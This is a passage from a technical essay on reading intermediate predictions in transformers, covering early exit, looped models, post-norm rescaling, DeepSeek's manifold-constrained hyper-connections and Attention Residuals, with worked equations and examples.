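Deciding separately for each token also worked better than always stopping at the same layer. But the reductions are modest, and they are measured in layers, not time. A layer of this GPT-2 has about 12.6 million weights, while its unembedding has 50,257 × 1,024, or about 51 million. Applying the unembedding once therefore takes roughly as much computation as four layers. Doing so after every layer would add far more computation than stopping early avoids, so a system needs a confidence test that takes less computation or has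 to check only a few layers.

Generating text adds a problem that this experiment avoided by testing one position per sentence. If a token stops at layer 20, later tokens that continue to layer 24 still need to attend to its states at layers 21 to 24, which were never computed. The system can copy the layer-20 state upwards, but then it relies on that state being a good substitute for every later state, not just the last.

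A safer option is to treat predictions from early layers as drafts. The full model checks several drafted tokens in one pass and replaces the first wrong one, so a bad early prediction slows generation without changing the output.

The GPT-2 savings are in the same range as the maximum savings that Hu's measurements implied for five of the six recent models. Training can move the settling point much further than a fitted matrix can. Stopping the specially trained vision transformer at layer 14 would skip 42% of its layers without lowering average accuracy, although classifying an image is a different task from predicting text.

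### Looped models

A looped transformer applies the same stack of layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation on harder inputs without having more weights. Whether its intermediate states approximate the final one depends on what each pass does, and using the same weights on every pass doesn't guarantee that they will.

Suppose one pass replaces a number h by (h + e)/2, where e is the input. If e is 4 and h starts at 0, the states are 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, approaching 4. The limit is a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. Each pass halves the remaining distance, so each state approximates the limit better than the one before.

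More generally, suppose a pass always shrinks the distance between two states to at most c times what it was, with c below 1. For a fixed input, the states then approach a single fixed point h*, and after t passes

‖h_t − h*‖ ≤ c^t · ‖h_0 − h*‖

With c = 0.5, ten passes reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original value. In this case, the approximation view follows from the mathematics, at least for the distance between states.

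This is useful only if the model supplies the input again on every pass. Without e, the rule becomes h/2, and repeating it moves any starting state toward 0, so the result doesn't depend on the input. If a model embeds its input only once and runs until it converges, it can't shrink all distances this way and still give different answers to different prompts.

A looped model can also use each pass for the next step of a calculation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied small looped transformers with three shared layers. One task gave the model a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, like "Anna, mother, employer, city". Training covered chains of up to 11 relations and scored only the final answer.

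In the first design, which adds the input again on every pass, the logit lens was applied at the answer position. After each pass, the top prediction was the entity reached at that point in the chain. This held every time, even on chains longer than those in training. The top prediction after the third pass was therefore the correct result of the third step, which could be unrelated to the final answer.

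Liang and colleagues supported this interpretation by replacing the state at the answer position in one example (the recipient) with a state from another (the donor). The next pass usually applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity.

The second design embeds the input once and spreads the work across positions. The entity reached after relation k became readable at that relation's position. Its peak probability was 0.95 to 1.00 within the training range and about 0.90 to 0.92 just beyond it. The probability could fall on later passes, so the last state at a position was not necessarily the most informative. On 64 chains of 14 relations, transplanting a state at the fifth relation changed the final answer to the matching alternative 73% of the time.

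Both designs became unreliable on much longer chains, partly because they rarely corrected their own mistakes. This is expected of step-by-step calculation, where a wrong entity at step 3 usually leads to a wrong entity at step 4. A process that converges to a fixed point instead shrinks a disturbance on every pass.

In the first design, each relation's state also encodes whether the model has already used that relation. The model needs this information to compute the answer, but it isn't an early version of the answer. Replacing an unused relation's state with its later, used version reduced accuracy at the fourteenth position to 9.4%, and adding back a single "unused" direction restored it to 93.8%.

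These are tiny models trained on artificial tasks, so larger looped models may behave differently. Liang and colleagues cite 2026 studies of fixed points in looped models by Blayney and colleagues and by Labovich. They also cite reports that extra passes can turn correct predictions into wrong ones. To check whether a model has reached a fixed point, one can run additional passes. If neither the state nor its reading changes much, the model has probably reached one, and earlier states can be compared with it.

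### How post-norm rescales earlier layers

Looping leaves open whether the layers add to the stream or rewrite it. Post-norm rewrites it after every sub-layer. Counting sub-layers separately, let u_k be the output of sub-layer k, and leave out the learned parameters and the subtraction of the mean for now. Then

h_(k+1) = (h_k + u_k)/σ_k

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the entries of h_k + u_k. Two steps give

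h_(k+2) = h_k/(σ_k σ_(k+1)) + u_k/(σ_k σ_(k+1)) + u_(k+1)/σ_(k+1)

Continuing to the last sub-layer K gives

h_K = h_k/(σ_k ⋯ σ_(K−1)) + Σ_i u_i/(σ_i ⋯ σ_(K−1))

An early state passes through more divisions than a late update, and the divisors depend on the prompt.

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2024) gives the divisor as √(σ_in² + σ_out² + 2σ_io), where σ_in and σ_out are the standard deviations of a sub-layer's input and output and σ_io is their covariance. If both standard deviations are 1 and the input and output are uncorrelated, the divisor is √2. Each layer has two sub-layers, so it halves the earlier state's coefficient, and 12 layers reduce it to 1/4,096. If the output's standard deviation is 0.5 instead, about 7% of the coefficient remains after 12 layers. A sub-layer that partly cancels its input can make the divisor smaller than 1, which increases the earlier state's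 coefficient.

These divisions change how much h_k contributes to the final state. Alone, they would not alter a reading that normalises the state anyway, but the learned γ and β can.

The logit lens in a pre-norm model is equivalent to setting the later sub-layers' outputs to zero. Doing the same in a post-norm model leaves those sub-layers' normalisations in place, so h_k must pass through each of them, with its own γ and β, before the unembedding. Applying the unembedding directly to h_k skips these normalisations, which may explain part of the poor result for unchanged states in BERT.

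### Several streams instead of one

Pre-norm keeps the sum exact, but it also makes the inputs to neighbouring layers very similar in the deeper part of the network, so additional layers contribute less. Zhu and colleagues, at ByteDance, considered this similarity a defect and wanted to reduce it, though it is often evidence for the approximation view.

Their hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with n parallel ones, all starting as copies of the embedded token. Write X_l for the table whose n rows are the streams. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the rows, writes its output back to them with different weights, and mixes the rows with each other:

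X_(l+1) = M_l X_l + w_l F_l(r_l X_l)

Here r_l holds the n reading weights, w_l holds the n writing weights, and M_l is an n × n mixing matrix. The model learns these weights and can adjust them for each token. After the last layer, it sums the streams and applies the usual normalisation and unembedding.

A model with about a billion parameters reached a validation loss of 2.781 with four streams, compared with 2.811 for the ordinary version. The learned weights did not help with only one stream. The inputs to neighbouring layers also became less similar, but this may be partly because layers read different mixtures of the streams, even if the streams themselves change little.

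The sum from an earlier state to the last one now becomes

X_L = (M_(L−1) ⋯ M_l) X_l + Σ_i (M_(L−1) ⋯ M_(i+1)) w_i F_i(r_i X_i)

Hyper-connections multiply the earlier state by the product of all later mixing matrices instead of by one, and they multiply each update by the matrices that follow it. Nothing in the original design limits the size of that product. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) found that it could amplify signals up to about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose training loss also surged unexpectedly.

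Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek fixed this by requiring every entry of M_l to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. They call the result manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two released models that use mHC, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion.

The column condition restores a familiar equation. If each column of M_l sums to 1, mixing moves material between streams without changing their total. Write s_l for the sum of the streams and c_i for the sum of the writing weights in w_i. Then

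s_L = s_l + c_l F_l(r_l X_l) + … + c_(L−1) F_(L−1)(r_(L−1) X_(L−1))

So the total again equals its earlier value plus the remaining updates, each scaled by a number. DeepSeek enforces the condition with 20 rounds of rescaling, so the columns sum to 1 only approximately. If the model adds its streams equally at the end, as the original hyper-connections do, the natural logit lens adds them at layer l, then normalises and unembeds the sum. As in a single-stream model, the equation doesn't show that this reading is close to the output.

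Reading one stream alone can make mixing between streams look like a change in the prediction. Suppose stream one is (2, 0) and stream two is (0, 2), and the mixing matrix keeps three quarters of each stream and exchanges the rest. The streams become (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Without normalisation, the probability of token A read from stream one falls from 0.88 to 0.73, even though no layer has added anything and the streams still sum to (2, 2).

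### Reading DeepSeek's four streams

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured how V4-Flash uses its four residual streams across 43 layers. The streams start identical but separate quickly. From layer 1 onwards, the average cosine similarity between pairs of streams was 0.40. The streams became more alike towards the output but were never identical again.

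A typical sub-layer used about two streams, and which ones it used changed with depth. In layers 0 to 21, 32 of the 44 sub-layers read mainly from streams 0 and 1, while 36 of the 42 sub-layers after that read mainly from streams 2 and 3. A researcher who followed only stream 0 might therefore conclude that a prediction had stopped developing when the later layers had only moved their work to other streams. Zhao and colleagues cite research on much smaller hyper-connection models in which one stream dominated throughout, so the right stream to follow depends on the model.

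Replacing the mixing matrices with the identity, which stops any exchange between streams, raised perplexity by only 1.9% in layers 22 to 42 but by 41% in layers 0 to 21. This suggests that in the second half, each stream is close to a plain sum of what the layers add to it. In the first half, a stream's content may end up in another stream before the output.

Setting each early matrix to its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2%. This is useful for reading an early X_l when the output stage gives the streams unequal weights, because a researcher can multiply X_l by the average later matrices before applying those weights. This accounts for the usual movement between streams without training a lens on the model's predictions, but it still omits everything the later layers would add.

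A fitted lens also has to change. Each of the four streams in V4-Flash has 4,096 numbers, so a map from all four to one final state has 16,384 × 4,096 entries, or about 67 million per layer. That is four times as many as a map from one stream. Fitting a map from only one stream would take less compute but could miss a prediction held in the others.

*Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the logit lens to each stream separately and also removes streams to see what changes, because similar streams can have different effects on the output. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses a related test from biology, removing information and then restoring part of it, and notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. These causal tests are worth running here because later layers may hardly use a stream that the logit lens can read.

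Future models may drop the mixing altogether. *GHC* (2026) defines a version, Identity Hyper-Connections, whose mixing matrix is always the identity. Each stream s then satisfies

x_L^(s) = x_l^(s) + Σ_i w_i^(s) F_i(r_i X_i)

which is the original sum with a learned weight on each update. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) also proposes an additive design and cites evidence that removing the mixing largely preserves quality.

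This seems to conflict with an early test by Xie and colleagues, in which learned mixing alone accounted for 0.022 of a total loss reduction of 0.027. But they added the mixing first, while every layer still read from and wrote to all the streams equally. Learned reading and writing weights might have provided much of the same benefit if they had been added first.

### Choosing among earlier outputs

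Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team introduced in 2026, go further and remove the running sum. Each layer instead takes a weighted average of the embedding and the separate outputs of all earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule for the input to layer l as

a_l = Σ_i α_(l,i) v_i, for i from 0 to l − 1

where v_0 is the embedded token and v_i is the output of layer i. The weights come from a softmax:

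α_(l,i) = exp(q_(l−1) · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(q_(l−1) · RMSNorm(v_j))

Each layer has a learned query vector q, which is the same for every token. The weights still vary from token to token because the layer outputs do. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) compares this rule with the ordinary pre-norm update, which in effect gives every earlier output a weight of one.

The equation h_L = h_l + remaining updates has no direct equivalent here, because the input to one layer isn't part of the input to the next. Suppose the first two layers output (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the coordinates are logits for tokens A and B, and ignore the embedding and normalisation. If layer 3 gives these vectors weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its input is (1.8, 0.2), which gives A a probability of 0.83. If the output stage gives the same vectors weights of 0.2 and 0.8, its input is (0.4, 1.6), and A's probability falls to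 0.23. The prediction changes from A to B even though both inputs combine the same two vectors.

Applying the unembedding to a_l therefore mainly shows which earlier outputs contribute most to layer l's input. If the output stage has its own query, a better test of whether the intermediate prediction is close to the final one is to apply that query to the outputs available by layer l, then normalise and unembed the resulting average. This gives the same prediction as keeping the attention weights from the full run and setting all later outputs to zero, because the two averages differ only in scale, which the final normalisation removes.

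Later layers can also give an earlier output little weight without erasing it. In an ordinary residual stream, an output that is needed only temporarily stays in the sum until a later layer subtracts it. Here the output stage can give it a weight near zero, so it may make up most of a middle layer's input and hardly affect the final prediction.

Keeping every layer's output takes memory, so a block version adds up the outputs within each block of layers and applies the weights to those sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses this version with four transformer layers per block. Within a block the outputs still form a plain sum, but the weight on that sum can change each time a layer adds to it. A reading taken partway through a block has to include the unfinished sum, whose weight may differ from the one the completed sum would get.
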